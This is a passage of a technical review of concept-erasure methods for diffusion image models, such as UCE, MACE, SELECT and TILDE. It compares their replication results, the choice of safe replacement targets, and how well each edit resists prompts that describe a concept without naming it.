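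| Test of UCE | Concepts erased together | Images still showing them | Effect on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 10 objects | 4.0% | CLIP 31.02 (31.32) |
| Deng and colleagues | the same 10 objects | 8.5% | CLIP 29.45 (31.43) |
| Bui and colleagues | 5 objects | 0% | other classes, top-5: 49.5% (97.6%) |
| Bui and colleagues | 25 objects | 0% | other classes, top-5: 0.1% (96.8%) |
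| Deng and colleagues | 50 objects | 0% | CLIP 22.23 (31.43) |
| Tu and colleagues | 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 pornographic concepts | 7.8% of objects, 9.9% of celebrities | CLIP 29.80 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 50 artists | | FID 15.10 (14.49) |
| Deng and colleagues | 50 artists | | FID 43.72 (13.60) |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile because both teams used the same method on the same number of artists, but one found almost no loss of quality and the other found severe damage. The number of concepts doesn't account for the results for objects either. The model still worked after edits to 64 mixed concepts in one laboratory but failed after edits to 25 objects in another.

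Several design differences could explain this. The most obvious is that Gandikota and colleagues erased one class at a time for their headline result, while Bui and colleagues erased five together. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten together with little effect on captions. Scoring doesn't explain it either. Bui and colleagues counted the top five guesses where the original test counted only the first, but accuracy on the surviving classes fell just as badly on the first guess alone, from 78.0% to 23.4%.

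The strength of the edit probably matters more. The formula trades erasure against preservation, and whoever runs the edit sets the weights. Bui and colleagues' version removed every trace of the unwanted classes, whereas the original left some garbage trucks and churches. Putting more weight on erasure would produce both the perfect erasure and the heavy damage they found. The choice of safe target can also matter. A preservation set would have helped, but the lack of one can't by itself explain the gap, because the original object tests didn't have one either.

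For artists, the preservation set is a more likely explanation. The original test erased 50 artists while preserving 950 others, so someone who runs the published code on 50 names without adding hundreds of others to protect is not repeating that test.

Software may also play a part. Bui and colleagues couldn't get UCE to run on Stable Diffusion 2.1 because of an implementation problem. Tu and colleagues report that UCE took 218 minutes, while Deng and colleagues measured about one minute. All three teams were presenting their own methods, so they had less reason to find good settings for UCE. Still, the re-tests show that UCE can fail badly at five or ten concepts even when competent people run it. The figure of 100 was for artists, with a very long preservation set.

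### Damage to what the concepts share

Tu and colleagues found that the more celebrities they erased, the worse the model became at drawing people in general. They call "person" the *supertype* of the celebrities, just as "bird" is the supertype of macaws and bald eagles.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose every celebrity's embedding has length 1 and is the sum of two parts: half of the embedding for "person", plus a part that belongs to that celebrity alone. As in the earlier toy example, let the old matrix be the identity and $\lambda = 0.1$. The safe target has no overlap with anything else. If one calculation erases $K$ celebrities, the part of the output for "person" that still points in its original direction is

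$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.25K}$$

Redirecting one celebrity leaves "person" with 77% of its original output, and redirecting ten leaves it with 25%. No single celebrity closely resembles "person", but all ten share the same component with it, so the most efficient way to redirect them all is to redirect that component.

Adding "person" to the preservation set helps, but the protection weakens as the list grows. The table also shows that making the edits one after another is worse.

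| Celebrities erased | One calculation | One calculation, "person" preserved | One edit after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 25% | 79% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 27% | 0% |

In a sequence, each edit starts from the matrix that the previous one produced and limits how far the weights move from that matrix, not from the original. Each celebrity edit therefore removes another 23% of what remains of "person". A joint calculation accounts for the overlap between the ten celebrities, so it doesn't redirect their shared component ten times.

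Later edits also disturb earlier ones. After the first edit, the first celebrity's output contains 0.91 times the safe target's output. After nine more edits, this rises to 1.61, because each one pushes the shared component further in the same direction. Calculating all ten edits jointly gives 0.97, close to the ideal value of 1.

Editing concepts in sequence can cause another problem, because each edit copies the output that the replacement concept has at the time. Suppose an editor redirects "Van Gogh" to "Monet", then later has to erase Monet as well and redirects "Monet" to "art". The second edit changes the response to "Van Gogh" only as far as the two names' embeddings overlap, so a prompt for Van Gogh may still produce images in Monet's style.

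A simple remedy for a closed-form edit is to keep the original weights and the full list of concepts, and recompute the whole edit whenever the list changes, which takes seconds or minutes. An editor who has only an already edited model can add the earlier concepts, with their new outputs, to the preservation set. UCE's debiasing procedure uses this method to protect professions it has already debiased.

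Methods that train the weights have no such easy solution. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD and a similar method, SDD, did more damage when they erased artists in sequence, with 1,000 training steps for each, so they gave each method 1,000 steps for the whole list instead. SPM (2024), which attaches a small adapter to the model for each concept, adds a training term to protect unrelated concepts during sequential erasure. This protection may be too strong for long lists. Tu and colleagues found that SPM left 65% of the unwanted objects recognisable, and Deng and colleagues found that 76.5% remained recognisable when they erased 50.

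### Protecting the rest at scale

MACE (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines training with a closed-form edit. It trains a separate LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module for each unwanted concept. Each module is added to a weight matrix and is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train than the full matrix. A segmentation tool marks where the concept appears in an image, and training reduces the attention weights between that region and the concept's name.

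Simply adding dozens of modules to one matrix would make them interfere, so MACE merges them. Tu and colleagues, who adopt this step, write it as an objective very close to UCE's. In the notation used here, with $U_i$ for the module that handles concept $c_i$, it is

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - (W_{\text{old}} + U_i)\,c_i\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert_2^2$$

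up to the weighting of the two sums. The second sum is UCE's preservation term. The first has a different intended output, which now comes from the trained module instead of from a safe target chosen in advance.

Deng and colleagues describe MACE as scaling to hundreds of concepts, but other teams' results for it vary almost as much as their results for UCE. With five classes, Bui and colleagues found that MACE kept the unwanted class out of the classifier's top five guesses in 97.6% of images and scored 72.8% on preserving the others, well above UCE's 49.5%. With 64 concepts, Tu and colleagues found it only slightly better than UCE at preserving objects (50.6% against 47.9%). Deng and colleagues found that it erased very little, with the classifier still recognising the ten Imagenette classes in 78.5% of images after the edit.

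Tu and colleagues' own method, SuPLoRA, uses fewer modules by grouping related concepts. A language model sorts the unwanted concepts under supertypes, so that all the birds share one module and all the celebrities another. Each module is a product $AB$, where $B$ acts on the embedding first. Before training, the team fixes $B$ so that it gives zero for the main directions of the supertype's embeddings, then trains only $A$. If $x$ is the embedding of "person" and $Bx = 0$, then $ABx = 0$ for any $A$, so training can't affect "person" through that module. Zhang and colleagues' strict rule similarly allows only changes with no effect on preserved embeddings. Unlike an entry in UCE's preservation set, SuPLoRA's protection of "person" can't be outweighed by a long list of celebrities to erase.

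On the test with 64 concepts, SuPLoRA left 4.2% of the objects and 7.5% of the celebrities recognisable. Its accuracy was 65.0% on objects outside the list, compared with 47.9% for UCE, and 83.4% on other celebrities, compared with 73.6% for UCE. The main results don't include scores for the unedited model, so they can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how much accuracy each one lost.

The careful choice of $B$ seems to explain only a small part of the gain for supertypes. In a separate comparison of how well pictures of "person", "bird" and so on matched their names, an ordinary LoRA module scored 25.19, one with a random, frozen $B$ scored 26.08, and SuPLoRA scored 26.21. Most of the improvement came from training fewer parameters. The choice of $B$ mattered more for objects outside the list, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 59.9% with the random $B$ and to 61.5% with SuPLoRA.

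Deng and colleagues wanted to edit the model without training it. Their method, ScaPre, addresses the interference in three ways. It penalises the directions in which the unwanted embeddings pile up, because edits conflict there. It also scores each row of the key and value matrices by how well its output indicates whether a prompt contains an unwanted concept, and concentrates the edit on the high-scoring rows. Finally, it pulls the correlations between the rows back towards those of the original matrix. ScaPre often aims for an output of zero instead of redirecting a concept to a safe target, so it is better described as related to remapping than as an example of it.

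ScaPre erased 50 objects in about two minutes. A classifier then recognised the unwanted classes in 3.9% of images, and the CLIP score on captions was 29.41. UCE erased the same 50 objects completely, but its CLIP score was only 22.23. With 50 artists erased, ScaPre's FID was 14.37, close to the unedited model's 13.60. The team claims that ScaPre can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best alternative at acceptable quality.

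Two things count against taking these results at face value. One is the formula as published. Before the last of the three steps, ScaPre finds the new matrix $W$ by solving

$$BW + WA = V^* C_E^T$$

where $A$ and $B$ contain the penalties and row scores, $C_E$ the unwanted embeddings and $V^*$ their intended outputs. If $V^*$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and because $A$ is positive definite and $B$ has no negative entries, the only solution is $W = 0$. That matrix would erase every concept in the model, and the last step as described leaves it at zero. The working code presumably does something that the formula omits, such as solving for a change to the old matrix.

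The results for competing methods are also strangely regular. On each of the 50 object classes, MACE's score is within one point of the score for FMN, a quite different method, and on most classes it is exactly one point lower. Separate runs of two unrelated methods are very unlikely to produce this pattern. At least the comparisons with other methods need independent replication.

SPEED, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, also edits the projections directly. The paper's title describes the erasure as "scalable, precise, and efficient", but Deng and colleagues classify SPEED as a single-concept method.

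### Is overlap a hard limit?

All these methods try to move some embeddings without moving their neighbours, and for a linear edit there is a minimum price for doing so. Take an unwanted concept $c$ and a preserved concept $n$, both of length 1, with similarity $\rho$. The similarity is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose the change $\Delta W$ leaves the output for $n$ exactly where it was. Then the part of $c$ that lies along $n$ can't contribute to moving $c$, and only the remainder can, which has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. To move the output for $c$ by a distance $s$, the change must therefore satisfy

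$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert \ge \frac{s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ is the most that the change can move any input of length 1. At a similarity of 0.6, the bound is 1.25 times $s$. At 0.99, it is about seven times $s$. Other concepts pay for this. If a third concept has an overlap of just 0.1 with the remainder's direction, the smallest possible edit moves it by $0.125s$ in the first case and $0.71s$ in the second. With a long preservation set, the remainder is whatever part of $c$ no combination of the preserved embeddings can reproduce, and the price rises as that part shrinks.

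So overlap limits any method that edits only these matrices, but it makes erasure impossible only if the remainder is zero. The bound doesn't apply to methods that train other layers, and it doesn't measure how similar real concepts are.

Deng and colleagues took five groups of five similar-looking classes, such as retrievers and other dogs, and erased two classes from each group. A good edit would bring the erased classes close to zero and leave the others at their old level.

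| Method | Erased classes | Lookalikes to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| MACE | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| ESD | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| ScaPre | 5.8% | 76.3% |

The first three methods in the table hardly distinguished between the two kinds of class, and differed only in how much they damaged both. ScaPre did distinguish between them. If that result holds up, the embeddings of lookalike classes are far enough apart for an edit of the key and value matrices to separate them, and UCE's losses come more from its objective and settings than from a limit that every method would face.

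Overlap between concepts still seems to cause problems. With soccer balls and volleyballs erased, ScaPre's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 60.8% on ping-pong balls and from 86.7% to 62.5% on tennis balls. In the group of cats, tabbies still appeared in 23.3% of images after the edit.

Overlap doesn't predict all the damage, either. Bui and colleagues erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on 25 ImageNet classes. The damage was mostly limited to closely related classes. For example, erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, damaged other dogs but left vehicles and most instruments unaffected. But two classes, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse whatever the team erased. The original model already drew both less reliably than the other classes, so concepts that a model draws poorly may be easier to damage. Erasing one class could also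 damage another much more than the reverse. Similarity between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so something besides overlap must affect which concepts are damaged.

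## Which safe target should be chosen?

How much an edit damages other concepts depends partly on the target chosen to replace the unwanted one. Most papers choose this target by convention. The simplest option is the empty prompt, which works for any concept. A generic word keeps more of the original request, such as "art" for a painter's name or "person" for a celebrity's. A parent category is even closer to the original, such as "dog" for "English springer".

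*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) states the convention as a rule. For objects, the target is the immediate parent category if there is a clear one, and otherwise a distinctly different concept of the same kind. A language model chooses the target by this rule. The target must also be something the image model can draw clearly, and it must not include or imply the unwanted concept. Read strictly, the last condition rules out the parent category, because "dog" includes English springers.

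The choice is harder when the unwanted concept is a person. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) note that "Barack Obama" could become "Person", "African American" or "U.S. president". They call the ideal replacement "inherently subjective" and leave the choice to the user.

### Why distance matters

One reason to expect the choice of target to matter is that the closed-form edit shifts each output in proportion to the distance between the unwanted concept and the safe target. A closer target therefore makes every shift smaller.

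In the two-dimensional example, the safe target had a similarity of 0 to the unwanted concept, and the neighbour $n$ moved by 0.77. If the target had a similarity of 0.9, a neighbour with the same overlap with the unwanted concept would move by 0.24. At a similarity of 0.99, it would move by 0.08.

The unwanted concept also moves less, by 1.29, 0.41 and 0.13 in the three cases. With a near-synonym as the target, the model would therefore keep drawing roughly what it drew before. The editor needs a target that is close to the unwanted concept in the embedding space but looks different in a picture.

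### Seven targets for the same object

Bui and colleagues tested the choice of target with NetFive, a set of 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a central class, such as the English springer, and four classes that resemble it. To find these four, they generated 500 images of the central class with the unedited model and checked which other classes appeared among a classifier's top ten predictions. The Clumber spaniel appeared for 315 of the 500 springer images, and the border collie for 39.

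The team then erased each central class using seven different safe targets: a synonym, two related concepts, the parent category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. After each edit, they generated 500 images for every class in the set and counted how often the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class.

The damage stayed local whatever the target, but its size varied. Bui and colleagues found that:

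- Synonyms did the least damage to neighbours and were the worst at erasing the unwanted class.
- Unrelated targets did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- Parent categories still harmed related classes. They also erased a little less thoroughly, for example when "garbage truck" became "truck".
- Close concepts that weren't synonyms preserved the other classes best in all five groups. Examples are "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" and "garbage truck" to "moving van".

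The result for parent categories is the most surprising because they are a common choice. A possible explanation is that "dog" covers many breeds, including springers, so it gives the model a less definite target.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be specific to one model. But the scoring may favour close targets. The Clumber spaniel is one of the four neighbours whose survival counts towards the score, and the paper's general training objective includes a term that protects the safe target. If the NetFive edits used that term, choosing the Clumber spaniel as the target would directly protect one of the four neighbours. The test also covers only objects, for which a classifier can supply a list of lookalikes. It's less obvious what the equivalent close target would be for a concept like nudity.

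### Letting the edit search for its own target

Choosing a neighbour by hand is slow for a long list of concepts, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). It trains the noise-removing network step by step instead of using a closed formula. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the edited ones, and the noisy latent left out, the objective for an unwanted concept $c$ is

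$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{c^*}\;\Big[\lVert \Phi_{\theta'}(c)-\Phi_{\theta}(c^*)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert \Phi_{\theta'}(c^*)-\Phi_{\theta}(c^*)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The outer problem is the edit, and its first term makes the edited model respond to the unwanted concept as the original model responded to the safe target. The second term keeps the response to the safe target unchanged.

The inner problem searches for the target $c^*$ that makes the same two terms as *large* as possible. The first term is small for synonyms of the unwanted concept, because the model already responds to them in almost the same way, so maximising it steers the search away from synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that the edit has already disturbed, which tend to be close neighbours of the unwanted concept because damage is local. The search therefore picks a concept that the edit is harming, and the next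 training step protects it.

AGE begins with the 100 vocabulary entries whose embeddings are most similar to the unwanted concept's, because checking every word at every step would take too long. It represents the target as a weighted mixture of these, starting with equal weights and using a function that concentrates the weight on a few entries. Each round makes one small adjustment to the mixture and one to the network.

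When five Imagenette classes were erased together, AGE kept the surviving classes among a classifier's top five predictions in 95.6% of images, compared with 97.6% for the unedited model, 79.9% for the best earlier method, and 49.5% for UCE. AGE kept the unwanted classes out of the top five in 95.7% of images, slightly fewer than MACE's 97.6%. AGE's advantage over UCE can't all come from its choice of target, because AGE also trains the network for 1,000 steps. The advantage was smaller for artists. AGE weakened the unwanted style more than UCE did (a CLIP score of 22.44 against 24.47), but UCE scored better on the artists to preserve (30.89 against 30.45).

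The vocabulary turned out to matter a great deal.

| Vocabulary for the search | Unwanted classes absent from top five | Other classes preserved, top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's 49,408 tokens | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Lookalikes suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

ChatGPT's list for "church" contained words like "chapel" and "shrine". The search chose them, and the edited model kept generating churches. Maximising the first term was supposed to prevent this, but the search can't avoid near-synonyms when the list contains little else. With the ImageNet vocabulary, the search began with close concepts and moved towards less related ones. This suggests that much of the protection against both bad extremes comes from how the list is compiled.

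AGE also erased concepts less thoroughly when the list was longer. When it erased all 25 NetFive classes together using the ImageNet vocabulary, preservation of other classes was 91.8%, but the unwanted classes were still among the top five guesses in 34.4% of images. Using the common English words instead lowered that to 19.8%, but preservation fell to 73.9%.

### Siblings instead of lookalikes

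Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, study how close a safe target can be to the unwanted concept before it is too close. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who proved the bound on closed-form edits.) They first use causal tracing to find where an edit has its effect. They put one edited cross-attention layer into the otherwise original model and measure how much the response to the unwanted concept weakens. They then restore the original layer and repeat the test with the next, through all 16 layers.

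The team did this for about 300 concepts and summarised how widely the effect was spread across the 16 layers. For celebrities, it was equivalent to an even spread over fewer than 4 layers, and the strongest layer alone accounted for 72% of it. For objects and artistic styles, it was equivalent to an even spread over about 10 layers. Celebrities were also much easier to erase with all seven kinds of target the team used. The team concludes that concepts with a widely spread effect are more sensitive to the choice of target.

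The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The "sensitivity" scores are averages over all the targets, so a concept that is equally hard to erase with every target would count as highly sensitive. The categories also seem to have been scored on different scales. The published averages imply a starting response of about 0.3 for objects and styles, which is typical of a CLIP similarity, and about 0.95 for celebrities, which is close to the rate at which a face detector recognises them. The correlations within each category avoid the problem of scale, but they show only a moderate link between a wider spread and weaker erasure (between 0.37 and 0.41 for what was left of the concept).

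A second experiment tests the choice of target directly. The team erased ten concepts, including cats, knives, the Eiffel Tower and Pikachu, and varied only the target.

| Kind of target | Example for "cat" | Fall in response to the unwanted concept | Damage to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the unwanted concept | kitten, house cat | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% |
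| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | wolf, rabbit, giraffe | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% |

The drops in the score look small, probably because it is a CLIP similarity, which stays well above zero even when the picture contains no cat. Siblings did better than generic targets on both measures. Unrelated targets erased most strongly but did about twice as much damage. For each point the response fell, neighbours suffered 0.15 points of damage with sibling targets, 0.18 with unrelated ones, 0.20 with generic ones, and 0.33 with overlapping ones. Synonyms therefore do the most damage relative to how much they erase, and their total damage is small only because they erase little.

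These results mostly agree with those from NetFive, except on lookalikes. Bui and colleagues found their best targets among classes that a classifier confuses with the unwanted one. In the SELECT experiment, lookalikes left more of the unwanted concept behind than siblings did. The team calls a good target a *sibling exclusive concept*, meaning that it shares a parent category with the unwanted concept but not its defining attributes. For example, a wolf and a cat are both animals, but people wouldn't mistake a picture of one for a picture of the other.

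SELECT, the method, chooses such a target before any editing starts:

1. A language model proposes siblings of the unwanted concept.
2. A second language model estimates how strongly each candidate evokes words associated with the unwanted concept. For "blood", these include "red", "wound" and "stain". SELECT discards candidates that evoke them strongly, because ordinary prompts containing such words might bring the unwanted concept back.
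3. SELECT substitutes each remaining candidate into typical prompts and measures how natural the new sentences are. The most natural candidate becomes the safe target.
4. The next-best candidates go into the preservation set, since they are the neighbours most at risk.

For "cat", the procedure chose "dog" as the target and put raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves into the preservation set. It chose "excavator" as the target for "garbage truck", "avocado" for "banana", and "Batman" for "Spider-Man".

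In tests of the closed-form method SPEED on nine objects, a classifier recognised the unwanted object in 45.9% of images when the target was the empty prompt, 35.6% when it was "ground", and 0.5% with SELECT. Accuracy on neighbours was almost the same, between 91.4% and 92.5%, so nearly all the gain was in erasure. However, "ground" is an odd target for an object such as a cat, and the test didn't include a parent category such as "animal". The preservation sets also differed, since SELECT protected neighbours while the runs with fixed targets protected unrelated concepts.

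The celebrity test is a fairer comparison, because every method preserved the same 100 people while erasing another 100. When Zhang and colleagues used SPEED and replaced the target "a person" with targets chosen by SELECT, recognition of the erased celebrities fell from 24.2% to 12.7%, and recognition of the preserved ones barely changed (89.3% and 88.7%). With MACE, erasure was already nearly complete, and SELECT lowered recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the preserved ones also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%. The target seems to make a real difference when the editing method would otherwise leave erasure well short of complete.

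For nudity, the team redirected the unwanted content to descriptions such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". With SPEED and the gardener target, the detector found 15 exposed body parts across the I2P images, compared with 75 when the target was "a person wearing clothes", 265 for the empty prompt, and 647 for the unedited model. However, general image quality was worse with the gardener than with the clothed person, with FID on everyday captions rising from 25.8 to 31.6.

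SELECT chooses each target separately, which causes problems on long lists because a sibling concept of one celebrity may be another celebrity on the list to erase. The team therefore left the individual lists of neighbours out of the tests on celebrities and artists, and they suggest choosing all targets jointly in future.

### A boundary instead of a destination

Some newer methods use a harmless prompt as the target but don't make the model treat the unwanted concept exactly like it. Chatthee and colleagues train the cross-attention matrices with two constraints. One pushes the unwanted concept's keys and values away from their old positions until they are different enough. The other pulls them towards the generic concept only if their similarity to it is below 40% of its original value. For example, "Barack Obama" has to stop producing Obama and stay somewhat person-like, without being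 treated as the average person.

*TEA* (2026) uses safe prompts even more loosely. It trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell unwanted prompts from safe ones, and pushes the unwanted ones across the boundary without specifying where they should land. To test whether the wording of the safe prompts mattered, the experimenters replaced prompts about dresses and swimwear with ones that left out the unwanted word. For example, "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach", and the erasure still worked. The method still requires someone to decide which prompts are safe, but not to name a substitute for the unwanted concept.

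### No target at all

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, go further and argue that naming a target is the wrong way to state the problem. A prompt doesn't have one correct picture. It has a distribution of possible pictures, some more likely than others, and a redirection doesn't specify what that distribution should be after the edit. George and colleagues define it first. Among all distributions that contain little enough of the unwanted concept, they want the one closest to the original model's. Under standard conditions, the solution is

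$$p^*(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{original}}(x \mid y)\,\exp(-\beta E(x))$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is the prompt, $E(x)$ measures how strongly the picture shows the unwanted concept, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pictures without the concept have $E(x) = 0$ and keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

Suppose the original model draws Pikachu for the prompt "a yellow cartoon animal" 50% of the time, a duck 30% of the time and a chick 20%. If the penalty divides Pikachu's probability by 100, the new shares are about 1%, 59% and 40%. Ducks are still one and a half times as common as chicks, and nobody had to choose a replacement for Pikachu.

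For the prompt "Pikachu", though, the model still has to draw something else. If the original model drew Pikachu 99% of the time and some other yellow toy 1% of the time, a strong enough penalty would leave mostly yellow toys. The original model's mistakes become the substitute, which may be sensible or strange because nobody chose it.

TILDE computes $E(x)$ from the CLIP similarity between a picture and a few short descriptions of the unwanted concept. Pictures below a threshold receive no penalty. In an experiment on Pikachu, removing this threshold reduced accuracy on related concepts from 76% to 8%. TILDE then trains small LoRA modules using a GFlowNet, which teaches a model to produce outcomes in proportion to a given weight. Ordinary reward training, which looks for the highest-scoring outcome, removed Pikachu just as well but reduced accuracy on general prompts from 88% to 33%, because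 the model kept producing a few safe pictures.

The table compares TILDE with UCE and Concept Ablation, a method that trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a broader one. A vision-language model judged the images. The first number in each cell is the share of images without the unwanted concept, and the second is accuracy on related concepts.

| Method | Objects | Characters and celebrities | Styles |
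|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 62% / 87% | 92% / 57% | 29% / 93% |
| Concept Ablation | 61% / 91% | 97% / 59% | 86% / 72% |
| TILDE | 97% / 72% | 99% / 64% | 88% / 76% |

For objects, TILDE forgets far more and preserves less, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. The most informative comparisons are with Concept Ablation on characters and styles, where the two methods forget about equally well and TILDE preserves four or five points more. This modest gain could come from the GFlowNet training as easily as from the absence of a target, though George and colleagues get these results without a preservation set. Adding prompts about related concepts to the training raised accuracy on Pikachu's neighbours from 76% to 84%.

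With TILDE, the editor still has to describe the unwanted concept for CLIP and set a threshold for how much of it to allow. The team acknowledges that ambiguous concepts, or ones that depend on how several things combine, may need a better detector than CLIP.

### What the user sees

These experiments evaluate a target by what it erases and preserves. None tests what users notice, so the following considerations are based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

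A close substitute is easy to miss. Someone who asks for an English springer and receives a Clumber spaniel might not notice the difference unless she knows the breeds, and could print the wrong dog in a breed guide. The classifier counts the same picture as a success. An unrelated picture, such as an airplane, would show her that something had gone wrong, although she might mistake it for a malfunction. A written notice would be clearer than either picture, but a provider who publishes the weights can't make other people's software display one.

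The targets that do the least damage to neighbouring concepts are also the hardest to recognise as substitutes, so protecting those concepts is in some tension with being honest with the user. If the user asks for a factual subject, a silent substitution gives them a false answer. The tension matters less for nudity, because most people would probably want a plausible clothed figure, particularly if they never asked for nudity.

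The choice of substitute can also affect other people and companies. SELECT redirects celebrities to other real people, and its list of replacements uses Lupita Nyong'o's name more than a dozen times. It seems wrong to protect one person from having her face generated by generating somebody else's instead. Replacing Spider-Man with Batman raises a similar problem, because another company owns Batman. Generic targets such as "person" avoid this, which may justify some extra collateral damage when the unwanted concept is a real person. For artists, SELECT mostly uses movements, such as Cubism or Art Deco, which avoids substituting one living painter for another.

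## Where else in the model can the redirection be made?

UCE redirects the embedding of a name, but a user can ask for the unwanted concept without naming it. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by erasing the Nintendo character Mario from Stable Diffusion with several methods. They gave each edited model prompts that used the name, such as "a photo of Mario", and one that described a "short stocky Italian plumber" with a red hat, blue overalls and a thick moustache, in the Mushroom Kingdom and in Nintendo's style. A vision-language model scored each picture's resemblance to a reference image, converted here to a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the same kind of score for ten other characters that the edit should have left alone.

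| Method | How it edits | Mario, named | Mario, described | Other characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | formula for keys and values | 9.6 | 77.3 | 94.8 |
| ESD | trains the image network | 9.8 | 48.5 | 72.2 |
| AP | trains the image network | 6.1 | 38.1 | 74.0 |
| AGE | trains the image network | 7.4 | 15.4 | 70.8 |
| ACE | trains the image network | 0.0 | 1.4 | 89.2 |

UCE preserved the other characters best and was by far the easiest to get around. AP is an earlier method from the group behind AGE. ACE, a 2025 method, almost closed the gap for Mario, but in another test it was the weakest of the five methods at erasing ten celebrities together. The Mario test covers one character and one description that nearly names him, so the exact scores mean little for other concepts. But the differences between the methods suggest that where and how an editor changes the model affects how broadly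 the edit applies.

UCE does badly here because its formula moves each embedding in proportion to its overlap with the unwanted one, and the embeddings for "plumber" and "hat" probably overlap very little with the one for "Mario". Adding those words to the list of unwanted concepts wouldn't help much, because the model should still be able to draw plumbers and hats. The words describe Mario only in combination, but the formula handles each embedding separately.

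Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, used a different test of how well a name represents a concept. They took six short phrases for each of several artists, characters and celebrities, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu". They computed the main directions in which the concept lies from the embeddings of these phrases, then trained a simple classifier within those directions to tell the concept from nine related ones. The classifier identified the concept in only 12.0% of longer, more varied prompts for it. When they built the classifier from the outputs of the cross-attention layers instead, using the same six phrases and the same number of vectors, it identified the concept in 64.3%.

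This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moon and colleagues report how many of the right prompts each classifier accepted but not how many wrong ones. A classifier that accepts more of everything would also score higher. The 12% also isn't a failure rate for UCE. On varied prompts from the same collection, UCE left the unwanted character in only 1.1% of images, but the unwanted style in 37.2%. So varied wording alone doesn't stop UCE from removing characters, though leaving out the name did in the Mario test.

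### More phrases for the same concept

One remedy is to give the existing methods more examples of the concept. Pham and colleagues argue that a concept covers a region of the embedding space and that its name marks only one point in that region. When they added moderate random noise to the embedding of "nudity", the model still produced 91 unsafe images, compared with 100 without the noise.

For methods that train the image network, the add-on *diversified unlearning* replaces the single name with about twenty phrases that use it in context. For example, "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" should produce what "a photo of a man waving" used to produce. With UCE, using whole phrases would erase "waving" along with the actor, so the add-on instead blends 99.9% of the name's embedding with 0.1% of the embedding of a related phrase, such as "a man". It also adds the related phrases to the preservation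 set.

With ten celebrities erased together, diversifying ESD cut the resemblance to them from 11.8 to 5.5 and raised the score for other celebrities from 31.7 to 46.2. UCE gained less, as resemblance fell from 4.5 to 2.8 but the score for other celebrities also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. When Pham and colleagues blended the names with random noise instead of related phrases, UCE erased about as well (2.9) and preserved other celebrities better (37.0). Since noise has no meaning, UCE's improvement probably doesn't come from capturing the concept's meaning more fully.

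Diversifying also failed to fix the problem of prompts that describe a concept without naming it. On the description of Mario, it improved the scores of AP (from 38.1 to 33.8) and AGE (from 15.4 to 9.4) but worsened those of UCE (from 77.3 to 84.6), ESD (from 48.5 to 59.1) and ACE (from 1.4 to 5.3). This isn't very surprising, because the added training phrases, such as "a photo of Mario fighting", still contain his name. For UCE, one of the related words the add-on protected was "plumber", which the description uses. That may be why UCE's score rose.

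### Training the image network

Instead of rewriting the keys and values, an editor can change how the image network uses them. The editor trains the network until its noise prediction for the unwanted concept matches the original network's prediction for the safe target, as in the first term of AGE's objective. Concept Ablation (Nupur Kumari and colleagues, 2023) does this with a broader category as the safe target. Selective Amnesia (Alvin Heng and Harold Soh, 2023) also trains the model towards a replacement, using techniques from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones.

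ESD, from the same year, needs no replacement concept. It trains the network towards

$$\Phi_{\theta}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left(\Phi_{\theta}(z_t, c) - \Phi_{\theta}(z_t, \varnothing)\right)$$

where $\Phi_{\theta}$ is the original network and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. If the prediction along some direction is 0 for the empty prompt and 1 for the unwanted concept, then $\eta = 1$ gives a training target of −1. With $\eta = 0$, ESD would simply redirect the concept to the empty prompt. With a larger value, it pushes the prediction past the empty prompt and away from the concept.

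These objectives apply to the model's output prediction, so training can change any layer that contributes to it. Training is slower than using UCE's formula, which needs only the embeddings of a few phrases. It has to cover noisy latents from many stages of denoising, and Pham and colleagues say it usually takes thousands of iterations.

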